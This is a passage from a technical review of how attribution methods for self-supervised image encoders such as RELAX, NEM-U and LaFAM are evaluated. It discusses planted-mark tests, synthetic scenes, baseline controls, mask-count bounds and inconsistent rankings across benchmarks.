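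A second encoder makes the result much more convincing. It is trained on the same photographs and marks, but the patterns for the two views are drawn independently, so they are useless for matching. The method is then applied to both encoders on the same test images. A method that responds only to sharp, colourful squares will highlight the mark for both. If the check above confirms that the second encoder ignores the mark, a faithful method should highlight it for the first encoder and much less for the second.

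The score must also suit the resolution of the maps. A 16 by 16 pixel mark covers about 0.5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. RELAX's masks have cells 32 pixels wide, so its maps will blur the mark into its surroundings. To allow for this, one can sum the importance values over a somewhat larger square or use a larger mark.

Masked autoencoders train on one view at a time, so the cue would have to help fill in hidden patches rather than be a mark shared by two views. For example, a small pattern could encode an artificial colour tint that varies from photograph to photograph. Reading the pattern would then help the encoder whenever too few visible patches revealed the tint.

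Finding a planted mark is easier than explaining most real representations, because the mark is compact, has clear borders and carries all the relevant information in one place. In an ordinary photograph, the leaves behind a bird may influence a representation through their texture, their colour and their tendency to appear with birds. Colour is especially difficult to identify. If an encoder relies on the overall colour of a picture, the correct map covers the whole picture, and no map of pixel scores can show that colour was the reason. Training a large encoder from scratch for such a test would also take a great deal of computation. Continuing to train an existing encoder on marked photographs takes less, but the result applies to the altered encoder, which may rely on the mark in a much simpler way than the original relies on ordinary content.

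### Explanations for pairs of images

SimCLR compares two views, so it is natural to explain the similarity of a pair, with one map for each image. Sammani and colleagues adapted deletion and insertion tests to this setting. Let $x_1^M$ and $x_2^M$ be the two images after the removal of their $M$ most important pixels. Simultaneous deletion alters both images and records

$$\cos\big(f(x_1^M), f(x_2^M)\big)$$

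Conditional deletion alters one image at a time and averages the two results:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\big(f(x_1^M), f(x_2)\big) + \cos\big(f(x_1), f(x_2^M)\big)\Big]$$

The insertion tests work the same way but start from heavily blurred images. The table gives some results for SimCLRv2, a later version of SimCLR, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Higher scores are better for insertion, and lower scores are better for deletion. Averaged Transforms, one of the paper's proposed methods, averages gradients over several strengths of an alteration such as blur. The version in the table also passes only positive gradients backwards.

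| Method | Simultaneous insertion | Simultaneous deletion | Conditional insertion | Conditional deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion of one image at a time | 0.781 | 0.748 | 0.611 | 0.217 |
| Occlusion of both images together | 0.757 | 0.632 | 0.602 | 0.278 |
| Grad-CAM on each image | 0.781 | 0.764 | 0.623 | 0.236 |
| Input times gradient | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.558 | 0.102 |
| Averaged Transforms | 0.901 | 0.915 | 0.680 | 0.075 |

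The two deletion tests give contradictory results. Of the 17 methods and variants in the paper, occlusion of both images has the best score on the simultaneous test and the worst on the conditional test, while Averaged Transforms has the worst score on the simultaneous test and nearly the best on the conditional test.

Sammani and colleagues suggest that the similarity persists in the simultaneous test because both images still contain the remaining context. A more basic problem arises if the removed pixels all take the same colour. Both images are then blank at the end of the test, so their similarity is exactly 1. The curve has to rise again at some point, and a method that quickly makes both images look equally damaged may get a bad score for finding the right pixels. Conditional deletion avoids this because one image always stays intact. It is the more sensible test, although the choice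 of fill affects it as much as it affects any other deletion test.

These metrics measure changes in the model's output and do not compare a map with a known answer. Pairs of images make known answers possible because the experimenter can control what the two images have in common. Sammani and colleagues came close to this by collecting 50 pairs that showed different objects with a similar texture, such as a tiger and a striped cat. The maps attributed the similarity to the texture in 64% of the pairs. The other 36% are ambiguous because the encoder may have used something else the images shared, such as pose or background.

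A stricter version would paste the same bird into two unrelated photographs and compare the similarity of the pair with and without it. If the similarity rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the bird accounts for most of it, and both maps should highlight the bird. Pasting also adds an unusual outline to both photographs, so a control pair with a different object pasted into each is needed to show that the encoder responds to the bird and not to the cut edges.

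### Sums and shifts

For some of the checks that Nishankar and colleagues ran on HiLRP, the right answer can be derived mathematically, without knowing what the network uses.

Under the conservation rule, the pixel scores should add up to the explained value, so the correct total is known. Nishankar and colleagues applied an earlier version of the procedure, without their new rules, to five recent transformer designs. The scores summed to zero on four of them and to about three times the class score on the fifth. The same maps still hit the marked object in 80% to 98% of the images, so a pointing game would not have revealed the fault. HiLRP's own sums are only approximate, as noted earlier. Even a correct sum would not show that the scores are in the right places.

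The right answer is also known for some shifted pictures. If shifting a picture does not change how a network processes it, apart from the shift, the map should move by the same distance. On a Swin transformer, which divides the image into windows, the authors shifted pictures by whole windows, which changed the network's internal values only slightly. Once aligned, HiLRP's maps from before and after the shift had a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for gradient maps. This shows that HiLRP is stable, but an edge detector would score 1. The shift test therefore works best alongside weight randomisation, which an edge detector fails.

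The same study also computed a reference by brute force. It cut each image into segments, added them in 64 random orders, and averaged how much each segment changed the class score. These averages estimate Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a result among contributors. Over 50 images, HiLRP's rank correlation with them was 0.53 on Swin and 0.53 and 0.42 on two other designs, PVT and EfficientViT. Grad-CAM's was 0.52, 0.45 and 0.08. With a margin of error of about 0.06, only the difference on EfficientViT is clear. The reference also depends on how the images are segmented and what fills the missing segments, so it is not neutral.

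All of these results concern class scores. The same checks would work equally well on HiLRP's label-free target, the similarity between an image and its mirror image, because they need only a number that the network computes. For self-supervised models, Nishankar and colleagues instead used 30 images to compare maps across six differently pretrained versions of one transformer, and concluded that the training objective determines what a model uses as evidence. That may be true, but the maps could differ without being correct. The evidence that HiLRP works on classifiers makes it a reasonable candidate for encoders, but a direct test on the mirror-image target is still needed to confirm that it works there.

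### Images with known factors

A computer can also generate the whole image. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) describes a data-generating process as a kind of renderer that produces a picture from factors such as the lighting and an object's type, colour and position. Identifiability theory studies when a model can recover those factors from the pictures alone. The recovery is never completely unique. For instance, a model might represent colour by its red, green and blue parts or by hue and brightness, and both descriptions produce the same images.

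Reizinger and colleagues review work proving that SimCLR training recovers the factors under certain conditions, including that the encoder loses no information and that alterations change all factors in a similar way. The crops used in practice do not change all factors similarly, and most such proofs also assume unlimited data and complete training. Reizinger and colleagues therefore call for theory closer to practice and for synthetic datasets as large as ImageNet with every factor recorded. They point out that ImageNet classification can only test factors that matter for its classes. A representation that also records which way a bird is facing does not score higher for it.

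Their proposal is about judging representations, but the same data could test attribution maps. Let $r$ be the renderer and $z$ the factors of a scene, so that the image is $r(z)$. To measure the effect of the large bird, remove it from the scene, render again, and record

$$\Delta = \big\lVert f(r(z)) - f(r(z^-)) \big\rVert$$

where $z^-$ describes the scene without the bird. The renderer draws the leaves that were behind it, so the tester needs no black square or blur, and the second picture is as realistic as the first. Comparing the two pictures also shows exactly which pixels the bird affected, including its shadow. One can do the same for the small bird and the branch, and check whether the map's total score for each object follows the order of the effects. Removing objects in combinations would reveal whether one bird makes the other redundant.

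Objects are the easy case for synthetic tests because they occupy separate regions. Factors that overlap may be harder to test. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggested, for example, that position and size may depend on the same pixels in disentangled autoencoders.

Take a white bar on a black line of pixels. Its size is the number of white pixels, and its position is the midpoint. Turning the black pixel just beyond the right end white adds 1 to the size and moves the midpoint by +0.5. Doing the same at the left end adds 1 to the size and moves the midpoint by −0.5. For the pixels just outside the left and right ends, the correct scores are

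$$\text{size: } (1,\; 1), \qquad \text{position: } (-0.5,\; 0.5)$$

The maps for the two factors highlight the same two pixels. Many methods discard the sign of a gradient, which makes the two maps identical apart from their scale, even though the factors are perfectly separate. A benchmark that required different factors to have different regions would mark a correct method as wrong. Instead, it should compute the expected map for each factor by changing the scene in small steps, and keep the signs.

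Smaller benchmarks with synthetic images already exist, including FunnyBirds and CLEVR-XAI. Nishankar and colleagues describe these benchmarks as narrow in scope and note that they mainly cover convolutional models. Rendered scenes also tend to have clean objects and simple backgrounds. They may differ greatly from the training data of an encoder trained on photographs, while an encoder trained on the scenes themselves may be much simpler than DINOv2 or DINOv3. A method could therefore rank every object correctly in a rendered scene and still fail on a cluttered photograph, where the evidence is spread over textures and context that no list of factors includes.

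Researchers can test in steps whether a result carries over. They could plant the same mark in rendered scenes and in photographs, train small and large encoders on each, and see whether the same methods find it every time. If a method succeeded only on the small encoder or only on the rendered scenes, its results would not carry over. If it succeeded everywhere, researchers could have some trust in it for finding compact cues, but less for finding leaves.

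## Which comparison methods and controls to use

A new attribution method can win a comparison because it is good or because the comparison method is poor. RELAX's main result is its lead over saliency, but the version of saliency that Wickstrøm and colleagues used explains a quantity that has little to do with the one RELAX explains.

### The gradient of the mean component

The saliency maps in the RELAX paper average the gradients of all $D$ components $f_d$ of the representation. Because differentiation is linear, the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average:

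$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \nabla f_d(x) = \nabla\Big(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} f_d(x)\Big)$$

The map therefore explains the mean of the representation's components. In a ResNet-50, whose outputs are never negative, this mean is the overall activity of the last layer. Two very different photographs can have the same mean, and rotating the representation space changes the mean.

Averaging the components also cancels effects with opposite signs. Suppose a toy encoder represents the photograph of the two birds as (3, 4). Brightening a pixel on the large bird by one unit changes this to (4, 3), while brightening a pixel of sky changes it to (3.1, 4.1). The bird pixel noticeably changes the representation's direction (its cosine similarity to the original is 0.96), but it gets a saliency of zero because the mean stays at 3.5. The sky pixel hardly changes the direction but gets a saliency of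 0.1. If a pixel's effects on 2,048 components had similar sizes and random signs, their average would be about 2% of their typical size.

Smoothed saliency averages the same gradient over noisy copies of the image, so it explains the same mean. Guided saliency discards negative gradients during backpropagation, so the equation does not hold exactly for it, but its target is no better defined.

### The gradient of similarity

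The obvious repair is to take the gradient of the quantity that RELAX explains, the cosine similarity to the original representation. This fails because, as noted earlier, the similarity is already at its maximum and its gradient is zero. To derive this, write $u = f(x)$ for the original representation and $v = f(\tilde{x})$ for that of the changed image. The derivative with respect to $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial \cos(u,v)}{\partial v} = \frac{1}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\Big(u - \frac{\langle u,v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v\Big)$$

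At the image itself, $v = u$, so the bracket is $u - u = 0$. By the chain rule, the gradient for every pixel is also zero, so the effect of a change begins at second order.

Adding noise does not help much. The gradient at a slightly noisy copy $x + \varepsilon$ is approximately $H\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and it averages to zero when the noise is symmetric. In practice, a program would return rounding errors instead of exact zeros. Rescaling the map to the range 0 to 1, a common step before scoring, would make those errors look like a real but very noisy explanation.

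The inner product has no such maximum. Its derivative with respect to $v$ is simply $u$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\tilde{x}} \langle f(x), f(\tilde{x})\rangle \Big|_{\tilde{x}=x} = \sum_d f_d(x)\,\nabla f_d(x)$$

This is the sum from RELAX's saliency, but with each component weighted by its own value. In the toy example, the bird pixel gets $3 - 4 = -1$ and the sky pixel gets $0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$, so the bird pixel now has the larger effect. But the scores describe the length of the representation, so the map is still wrong for a user who cares about its direction.

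### Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP

Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP avoid the zero gradient because they collect gradients at points between a reference image and the photograph, far from the photograph itself. They work with any differentiable target, so if a new method explains cosine similarity, they should too. Any difference in scores then comes from the attribution method alone. For the toy encoder, a black reference image with the representation (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the photograph, so the Integrated Gradients scores add up to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

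Lin and colleagues make such a comparison in the class-probability tests described earlier, which combine RELAX's target with RISE, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP. The table shows the results for images in the corpus class, with RISE listed as RELAX. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Encoder and test | RELAX | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
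| SimCLR, insertion | 0.396 | 0.362 | 0.409 |
| SimSiam, insertion | 0.630 | 0.403 | 0.500 |
| X-rays, insertion | 0.704 | 0.631 | 0.691 |
| SimCLR, deletion | 0.160 | 0.136 | 0.131 |
| SimSiam, deletion | 0.283 | 0.249 | 0.244 |
| X-rays, deletion | 0.600 | 0.513 | 0.523 |

RELAX is best on insertion for two encoders but worst on deletion for all three, a much less consistent result than its clear lead over saliency. The split may be partly due to the format of the maps, since deleting scattered pixels damages textures throughout the image, while inserting a compact region shows the network something recognisable. Both gradient methods also scored higher than RELAX in the monotonicity test of Møller and colleagues. RELAX keeps its lead on localisation, where its relevance rank for SimCLR on VOC is 0.709, compared with 0.530 for Integrated Gradients.

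### Random scores

On the X-ray insertion test, Integrated Gradients scores 0.631, with a 95% interval of ±0.040, and random attributions score 0.624. On this measure, its maps are therefore indistinguishable from noise. The test can still produce clearly higher scores, since COCOA's full target with the same attribution method reaches 0.807. Lin and colleagues included the random baseline in their table, and more papers should do so. The monotonicity results for RELAX and NEM-U have no random baseline, so it is unknown how a random map would compare with NEM-U's 0.568.

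Random scores need the same format as the maps they are compared with. For RELAX, a suitable control is a 7 by 7 grid of random numbers, enlarged in the same way as the masks. For a binary mask, the control is a random region of the same size and similar shape.

### Centred maps and edge detectors

Random scores give the result expected by chance, but a map can do better than that without any information about the encoder. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so a map that always highlights the centre will often overlap with an object. In the earlier 4 by 4 image of the birds, a map that marked only the four central pixels would place two of them on the large bird, a share of 0.5, compared with 0.31 for random scores.

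An edge detector scores well on many tests because objects have outlines and networks respond to them. It is the right control for methods that produce thin, detailed maps, such as saliency and sometimes SEAMS.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, used all three controls to test the measures themselves. They applied 14 measures to a random map, an edge filter, a centred Gaussian and nine real attribution methods, using 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. A good measure of faithfulness should rank all three controls near the bottom, but none of the six they tried did so for every network and dataset. Two deletion measures ranked the random map highly on a ResNet-50, and one version of monotonicity ranked the Gaussian first or last depending on the dataset. The six faithfulness measures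 include the version of monotonicity that the RELAX and NEM-U papers use.

Each control also passes some tests for reasons unrelated to how well it explains the network. The random map did well when Stassin and colleagues randomised the network's weights, because a new map is drawn each time. The Gaussian is perfectly stable under slight changes to the image because it doesn't depend on the image. Evaluators should therefore report all three on every measure. These experiments used classifiers, and nobody seems to have repeated them on self-supervised encoders, where the measures have additional weaknesses.

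Another control, which requires no new maps, is to score each photograph with the map of a different photograph. The mismatched map keeps the method's resolution, typical spread of values and usual bias towards the centre. If it scores nearly as well as the correct map, the method's score mostly reflects where objects usually appear in photographs.

### The complement of the mask

When a method is meant to find the important region of an image, its evaluation should also measure how well the rest of the image preserves the representation. For SimCLR, the rest of the image preserves it slightly better than NEM-U's region does, which the region's score alone would not show. For a ranked map, the equivalent control is the reversed ranking.

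Because the complement is usually larger than the region itself, the comparison also needs a control of equal area. For SimCLR, NEM-U's region covers 21% of the average VOC photograph. One could move or mirror that region so that it lies entirely within the complement, and repeat this for several positions. If the moved regions preserve the representation equally well, many parts of the photograph contain enough evidence for the encoder, and the mask marks only one of them.

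### Attention and activation maps

Encoders produce their own maps when they process an image. A vision transformer has attention weights, which determine how much each patch contributes to the summary of the image, and a convolutional network has activation maps, which show how strongly each channel responds at each position. These maps are not strictly controls, because they depend on the encoder. But computing them takes only one pass through the network, and a new method should improve on them.

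Møller and colleagues compared NEM-U with DINO's attention maps. The table adds their figures for RELAX on the same encoder.

| Map | Rank, VOC | Rank, COCO | Mass, VOC | Mass, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO's attention | 0.687 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.646 |
| NEM-U | 0.738 | 0.638 | 0.749 | 0.688 |
| RELAX | 0.761 | 0.725 | 0.642 | 0.592 |

The attention maps beat NEM-U on relevance rank for COCO and beat RELAX on relevance mass for both datasets. Møller and colleagues conclude that NEM-U generally localises better. This is true for three of the four combinations of dataset and metric, but its advantage over attention maps, which the model already computes, is modest.

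For convolutional encoders the result is starker. Karjauv and Albayrak (2024), in *LaFAM*, average the activation maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer over its $K$ channels and enlarge the result to the size of the image:

$$\bar{A}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A^k_{ij}$$

The comparison with RELAX used SimCLR and SwAV, with 11,294 photographs from ImageNet-S (a version of ImageNet with outlined objects) and 753 from VOC. It included only images whose marked objects all belonged to one class. The table gives percentages.

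| Encoder and dataset | Pointing game, RELAX | Pointing game, LaFAM | Rank, RELAX | Rank, LaFAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ImageNet-S | 88.3 | 92.1 | 58.1 | 61.4 |
| SimCLR, VOC | 91.6 | 94.7 | 54.6 | 58.7 |
| SwAV, ImageNet-S | 85.5 | 89.9 | 53.6 | 64.7 |
| SwAV, VOC | 82.7 | 93.6 | 46.4 | 61.1 |

LaFAM also leads on every other localisation score in the paper. RELAX ran with 2,048 masks instead of its usual 3,000, and Karjauv and Albayrak enlarged all maps in blocks. These choices may have lowered RELAX's scores by a few points, but it is hard to explain gaps of 11 to 15 points for SwAV by them alone.

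This result is odd once one works out what LaFAM explains. A ResNet-50 computes component $k$ of its representation by averaging $A^k$ over all $P$ positions, so

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i,j} \bar{A}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k$$

The right-hand side is the mean component, which RELAX's saliency maps also explain. One method with this target scores clearly below RELAX on localisation, and another scores above it. The layer at which a method works seems to affect these scores more than the quantity it explains. Karjauv and Albayrak did not test faithfulness, so their results do not show that LaFAM explains SimCLR or SwAV better than RELAX does.

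A small change would give LaFAM a more useful target. Weighting each channel by its component of the representation gives the map

$$B_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} B_{ij} = \lVert h \rVert^2$$

Suppose the last layer has two channels and two positions. The first channel's activations are 4 and 2, and the second's are 0 and 8. Averaging each channel over the positions gives the representation (3, 4). Each position's score is the dot product of its activations with the representation, divided by the number of positions. The scores are 6 and 19, which add up to 25, the squared length of the representation. Label-free importance attributes this same quantity, and these scores divide it among the last layer's positions without running the model again.

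Enlarging the map can misplace the evidence, because each position in the last layer responds to a large part of the photograph, not just the area directly beneath it.

### Resolution

Rao and colleagues show how much such differences can distort a comparison. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last step of a classifier, from the final convolutional layer to the class score, while Integrated Gradients explains the whole network down to the pixels. When the researchers applied both methods at the final layer, the two placed about the same share of their scores on the correct cell of a photograph grid.

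A blur can achieve something similar at pixel level. Rao and colleagues smoothed Integrated Gradients maps with a Gaussian filter. With a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, on grids 448 pixels wide, the smoothed maps beat Grad-CAM on VGG19, a classifier without batch normalisation, even though they explain many more layers. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores also rose from 0.3 to 0.78, meaning they tended to succeed and fail on the same images. Neighbouring pixels often have noisy scores of opposite sign, which the blur cancels out, leaving positive scores around the right object and negative ones elsewhere.

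This matters for RELAX, whose maps are already smooth because its masks have cells 32 pixels wide. Anyone who compares it with Integrated Gradients should blur the gradient maps to a similar scale and report results with and without the blur. Smoothing also improved Integrated Gradients on a ResNet, but it did not reliably help input times gradient on networks with batch normalisation, which centres its inputs and so scrambles the signs of their contributions. ResNet-50 encoders use batch normalisation.

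Papers still compare methods that work at different resolutions. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) compares its method for vision transformers with six others, two of which score whole patches, so their maps must be enlarged to pixel size. One of the four standard models it tests is DINO with a classifier, so the maps explain class scores. On grids of photographs, its method places 51.3% of the attribution for DINO correctly, compared with 50.0% for a version of layer-wise relevance propagation and 37.0% for Integrated Gradients. New methods for transformers should also be compared with relevance propagation, because Integrated Gradients is too easy to beat.

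Their localisation tables have no control rows. If the grids had four cells, as in Rao and colleagues' tests, chance would be 25%, and LeGrad, another transformer method, would barely exceed it at 29.0%. On ordinary photographs, even the weakest method places 70% of its scores inside the marked box for DINO. Without a uniform map for comparison, a reader cannot tell how much of that 70% is due to the size of the boxes.

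### Settings and computing time

Møller and colleagues chose the weights in NEM-U's loss by eye on held-out training images, and these weights affect its scores on both COCO and VOC. For the encoder trained with labels, nine combinations of weights gave a relevance mass between 0.441 and 0.784 on COCO. The chosen combination scored 0.697, so they did not simply pick the one with the highest score. But three of the nine scored below RELAX's 0.556, and a person looking at the masks would probably have rejected those.

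RELAX has settings too, such as the size of the mask cells and the share of the image that stays visible. Karjauv and Albayrak suggest that smaller cells and more masks would improve it. A fair comparison would try the same number of settings for each method and choose among them by the same rule, using images left out of the final scores. NEM-U has the further advantage of training on thousands of photographs from the dataset used for testing, whereas RELAX and the gradient methods use none.

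Computing time differs by a factor of a thousand. Møller and colleagues measured the average time per image on one graphics card:

| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| NEM-U | 0.002 |
| Saliency | 0.007 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.011 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.072 |
| RELAX | 2.048 |

The figure for NEM-U excludes training time. If training took an hour, NEM-U would be faster overall than RELAX after about 1,800 images, but faster than Gradient SHAP only after about 400,000. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may suit users who need only a few explanations.

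A slow method can also be more accurate just because it runs longer. Integrated Gradients could compute 28 maps, each from a different reference image, and average them in the two seconds that RELAX takes. Comparing methods at equal running time would show whether RELAX's masks are a better use of that time.

### How many masks RELAX needs

RELAX's maps vary from run to run because the masks are random. As noted earlier, the preprint's own bound does not support its claim of an error below 0.01 with 99% probability. With 3,000 masks, the bound limits the probability of a larger error to

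$$2\exp(-2 \cdot 3000 \cdot 0.01^2) \approx 1.10$$

No probability exceeds 1, so this is no guarantee at all.

Wickstrøm and colleagues may make a weaker claim in the 2023 journal version. *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, cites that version for an error of 0.035 with 95% probability. That claim would be correct, since the bound gives an error of 0.025 for 3,000 masks at 95% probability.

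REPEAT also proposes a tighter bound. The original one allows similarities anywhere between 0 and 1, but on 1,000 VOC photographs with 1,000 masks each, the similarities lay between $a = 0.50$ and $b = 0.84$. The new bound multiplies the number of masks by this range:

$$N \geq (b - a)\,\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

For an error of $t = 0.035$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 512 masks, but the paper reports 1,258. Multiplying by 0.84 instead of 0.34 gives a number close to the reported one.

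RELAX averages the product of the similarity and the pixel's mask value. This product is zero whenever the mask hides the pixel, so it ranges from 0 to 0.84, whatever the smallest similarity is. The standard inequality uses the square of the range, which gives about 1,060 masks. So 1,258 masks are enough if no similarity exceeds 0.84, but the 512 from the printed formula are not. An error of 0.01 with 99% confidence would still require about 18,700 masks.

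These bounds may matter less than they seem to, because RELAX's experiments use a slightly different score. The one-pass version used there divides by the sum of a pixel's mask values instead of the number of masks. Suppose every masked version of a photograph gives a similarity of 0.67, so no pixel matters more than another. If one pixel is visible in 1,530 of 3,000 masks and another in 1,470, dividing by 3,000 gives them scores of 0.342 and 0.328, a difference due only to chance. Dividing by the number of masks that show each pixel gives both a score of 0.67.

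The preprint also measured the error directly on ten images, using estimates from 10,000 masks as the ground truth, and found it far below the bound. The simplest check for a new study is to split the masks into two halves, compute a map from each, and correlate the two maps. If the top-ranked pixels differ between the maps, no comparison of rankings with another method can be trusted.

### Uncertainty from repeated runs

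REPEAT turns this idea into an uncertainty estimate. It runs RELAX ten times with about 1,000 masks each. In each run, it marks a pixel as important if its score exceeds the map's average. A pixel marked in all ten runs counts as certainly important, and one marked in five is doubtful. RELAX's own uncertainty estimate instead measures the spread of similarities, which can be large even for a pixel that every run would rank highly.

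REPEAT's calculation does not quite achieve this. Before averaging, it multiplies each "important" mark by the pixel's score as a share of the map's maximum. It then treats the average $\bar{p}$ as a probability and computes the uncertainty as $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$. If a pixel exceeds the average in all ten runs and scores 60% of the maximum each time, its $\bar{p}$ is 0.6 and its uncertainty is 0.24, close to the highest possible value of 0.25, even though the runs agree completely. The distortion is small with RELAX because its scores differ little between pixels, but it could be severe with other methods. Using only the share of runs that mark the pixel as important would avoid it.

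In the experiments, REPEAT's uncertainty was higher for satellite images than for ordinary photographs, as it should be for unfamiliar input. On a ResNet-50, REPEAT scored 1.000 at telling the two apart and RELAX scored 0.000, where 0.5 is chance. RELAX's uncertainty also separated the two groups perfectly, but it was higher for the ordinary photographs. With small pictures of clothing and a vision transformer, REPEAT's score fell to 0.001. All of these encoders learned from labels, so the results may not carry over to self-supervised ones.

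Agreement between runs also measures only the noise from random masks. With enough masks, every run would give the same map and the plain share would be 0 or 1 for almost every pixel, even if the map were wrong. REPEAT is therefore useful for deciding whether a difference between two maps is larger than the sampling error, but the controls are needed to test whether the maps are correct.

### Recommended comparisons

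The table lists the comparison methods and controls that a new method for self-supervised encoders should face, with the claim that each one tests.

| Comparison method or control | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP on the same target, with and without blur | The new method divides this target among the pixels better than existing gradient methods do |
| RELAX, with its settings chosen by the same rule | The new method improves on random masking |
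| Layer-wise relevance propagation, for transformers | The new method improves on methods designed for the architecture |
| Attention maps, or activation maps weighted by the representation | The new method adds something to what one pass through the encoder provides |
| Random scores at the same resolution, or random regions of the same size and shape | The score is better than chance |
| A centred Gaussian | The score does not come from the usual position of objects |
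| An edge detector | The score does not come from outlines in the image |
| The map of another photograph | The map is specific to this photograph |
| The complement, and regions of equal size within it | The selected region matters more than the rest of the image |
| Repeated runs with new random masks | The difference between two methods exceeds the sampling error |

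## How far the measures agree, and what a sounder protocol would measure

Even with good comparison methods and controls, a ranking is unreliable if a small change in the test reverses it. Some published rankings of attribution methods contradict each other, and large studies of classifiers suggest that such contradictions are common.

### Two contradictions

Wickstrøm et al. and Møller et al. both measured monotonicity for a ResNet-50 trained with labels. U-RELAX did better than RELAX in Wickstrøm et al. (23.6 against 18.3) but worse in Møller et al. (0.441 against 0.463). A faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain the reversal, because Wickstrøm and Robert Jenssen co-wrote both papers.

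A more likely cause is the classifier that supplied the uncertainties, which was AlexNet in the first study and the explained network itself in the second. U-RELAX sets many scores to zero, which leaves those regions tied. Suppose a map ranks four regions of the bird photograph as large bird, small bird, leaves and sky, and U-RELAX then sets the leaves and the sky to zero. If the classifier's uncertainties follow the map's original order, the tie removes a correct ranking and monotonicity falls from 1 to 0.95. If the classifier instead ranks the sky above the leaves, the tie removes an incorrect ranking and monotonicity rises from 0.8 to 0.95.

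A map of one network probably ranks the minor regions less accurately for another, so the filter should help more when AlexNet supplies the uncertainties. This explanation is incomplete because U-RELAX removes uncertain regions, which are not always minor. Wickstrøm and colleagues also chose the threshold partly for the monotonicity it gave in their own test. Running both methods with both classifiers on the same images would show which difference matters.

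The second contradiction occurs within a single study. In Lin and colleagues' class-probability tests on SimCLR, RELAX beats Integrated Gradients on insertion but loses to it on deletion, although both tests use the same encoder, images, probe and explanation target.

Redundancy in the photograph can produce this pattern. Suppose a classifier gives "bird" a probability of 1 if at least one of the two birds is completely visible, and 0 otherwise. One map ranks both halves of the large bird first, and the other ranks one half of each bird first. The table shows the probability after each step.

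| Test and map | 0 pieces | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, whole bird first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Insertion, half of each bird first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Deletion, whole bird first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Deletion, half of each bird first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |

The first map scores better on insertion and the second on deletion, though neither is wrong. RELAX's coarse masks tend to highlight compact regions, like the first map, while Integrated Gradients scatters its highest scores, like the second.

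### Rankings across classifiers and datasets

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how well rankings of attribution methods hold across settings. They used eight methods, six convolutional classifiers and four datasets (satellite images, food, scenes and ImageNet). In each test, they removed pixels and recorded how the classifier's accuracy fell. They started with either the most important pixels or the least important, the latter being in effect an insertion test. They ran 26 combinations of classifier, dataset and removal order.

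They then compared rankings by Spearman correlation and counted values above 0.8 as strong. Two of the 18 correlations between classifiers on the same dataset were strong, as were five of the 18 between datasets for the same classifier. None of the nine correlations between the two removal orders was strong, so the conflict between insertion and deletion in Lin and colleagues' results is not unusual. The threshold is fairly strict, though. With eight methods, moving the top one to fifth place lowers the correlation to 0.76.

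Rankings were much more stable within one training run. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the rankings after 100 and 150 epochs differed only slightly from the final ranking after 200. So a late checkpoint can probably replace the finished network in such a test, but a different network cannot.

Duan and colleagues combine all 26 results into one leaderboard. The difference between two methods' scores is meant to reflect how often one beats the other:

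$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

where $P$ is the share of combinations in which method $p$ ranks above method $q$. Input times gradient comes first with 2.32 and Integrated Gradients second with 2.07. By this formula, the gap corresponds to winning about 56% of the combinations, or roughly 15 of 26, which is close to a tie.

Duan and colleagues hope that a wide range of tests will neutralise the bias from removing pixels, but averaging cannot remove a bias that all the tests share. The top three methods (the third is DeepLift) all take the pixel's value into account, which Picard and colleagues showed is an advantage when removed pixels are filled with zeros. If Duan and colleagues used zeros, as is common, the leaderboard may partly reflect that choice. Satellite images also account for 10 of the 26 combinations, so they influence the leaderboard more than the other datasets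 do.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about newer architectures in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a separate paper from the HiLRP study that Nishankar also led. They compared 13 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and seven transformer models, with the predicted class as the explanation target.

On the pointing game, the average correlation between the rankings for two models was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Grad-CAM hit the box around the object in 98% of images on the ResNet-50 but only 55% on one version of EfficientViT, below the roughly 61% expected from a random point. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to EfficientViT's linear attention, which spreads information across the whole image.

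The ranking also depended on whether they marked the object with a box or with its exact outline. On a Swin transformer, Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel always fell inside the box, but only 51% of Grad-CAM's total score fell inside the outline. VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary between noisy copies of an image, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models when scored by the outline.

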